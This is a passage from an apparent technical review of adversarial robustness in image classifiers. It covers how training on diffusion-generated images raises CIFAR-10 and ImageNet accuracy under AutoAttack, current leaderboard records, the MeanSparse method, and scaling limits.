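In the simpler method that lasted, the defender trains a generator on the training set, samples many new labeled images from it, and runs ordinary adversarial training on the real and generated images together. The attack used in training perturbs pixels as usual and leaves the latent code unchanged. The generator is used only to produce varied, correctly labeled images, which reduces overfitting.

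Bartoldson and colleagues trace this approach to several papers from 2021. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used up to 50 million images from a diffusion model and reached 70.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to 73.7% with a larger network and 300 million different generated images, training on one real image for every seven generated ones. Another of their networks reached 71.7% without training on any real images, although the generator had learned from them.

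*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) collects results showing how much the extra images contribute. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Generated images | Network | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6 | 55.3 |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.4 | 64.0 |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4 | 67.3 |
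| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3 | 70.7 |

The first number in a network's name is its depth and the second is its width. The network trained on a million generated images is shallower than the one trained without any, so the first gain of almost nine points can't be due to size. Using 20 million images instead of 1 million and training for longer added another three points on the same network. The last step also used a much larger network, so its gain can't be attributed to the data alone.

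On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Huang and colleagues found that training on 4 million generated images raised accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 54.3% for one network and from 51.6% to 54.9% for another. Both networks started from weights pretrained without labels. Training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model raised the first network's accuracy further, to 56.4%.

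The quality of the images matters too. Bartoldson and colleagues compared seven sets of generated images using FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. With the worst set, adding more images stopped being useful much sooner.

### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. It excludes defenses that use randomness or run an optimization loop at test time, such as Defense-GAN and most diffusion purifiers. Huang and colleagues explain that adaptive attacks often break such defenses and that testing them properly takes more care.

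*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust image classifiers as of July 2026. The best on CIFAR-10 had 75.3% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images. The best on ImageNet had 62.1% accuracy under attack, at the smaller budget of 4/255, and 78.8% on clean images. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so the records had stood for about two years. On clean images, the best ordinary classifiers reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, so the robust ones were still about 6 and 12 points less accurate.

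*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set both records by modifying networks that were already robust. Before each activation function, the method replaces any value close to that feature's average with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could use. This raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 73.7% to 75.3%, and that of an ImageNet network from 59.6% to 62.1%. The replacement step has zero gradient near the average, so these gains are less certain than the robustness the networks already had.

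The CIFAR-10 record therefore depends heavily on generated data. About 12 of the 20 points between 55.3% and 75.3% came with the first 20 million generated images, on a network no larger than the one trained without them. The rest came from larger networks, more images and the MeanSparse step. The contribution of generated data is less clear on ImageNet. Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 robust models there as trained without additional data, but images from a generator trained on ImageNet may not count as additional. Huang and colleagues measured gains of three to five points, which are better evidence.

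Generated data also helps networks whose robustness comes with a proof. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks built to limit how fast their output can change as the input changes, reports gains of up to 8 points in certified accuracy. It also cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that more data and computing alone won't make CIFAR-10 classifiers much more robust. They fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The estimate extrapolates far beyond their largest run, which used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, and assumes no better training method.

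Part of the remaining error comes from attacks that change what the image shows. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class, and some of these clearly showed another one. To fool a robust network, an attack has to change what the picture shows, and a perturbation of 8/255 is sometimes enough to do that on such small images. By definition, those 727 images are not adversarial examples, and leaving them out raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.
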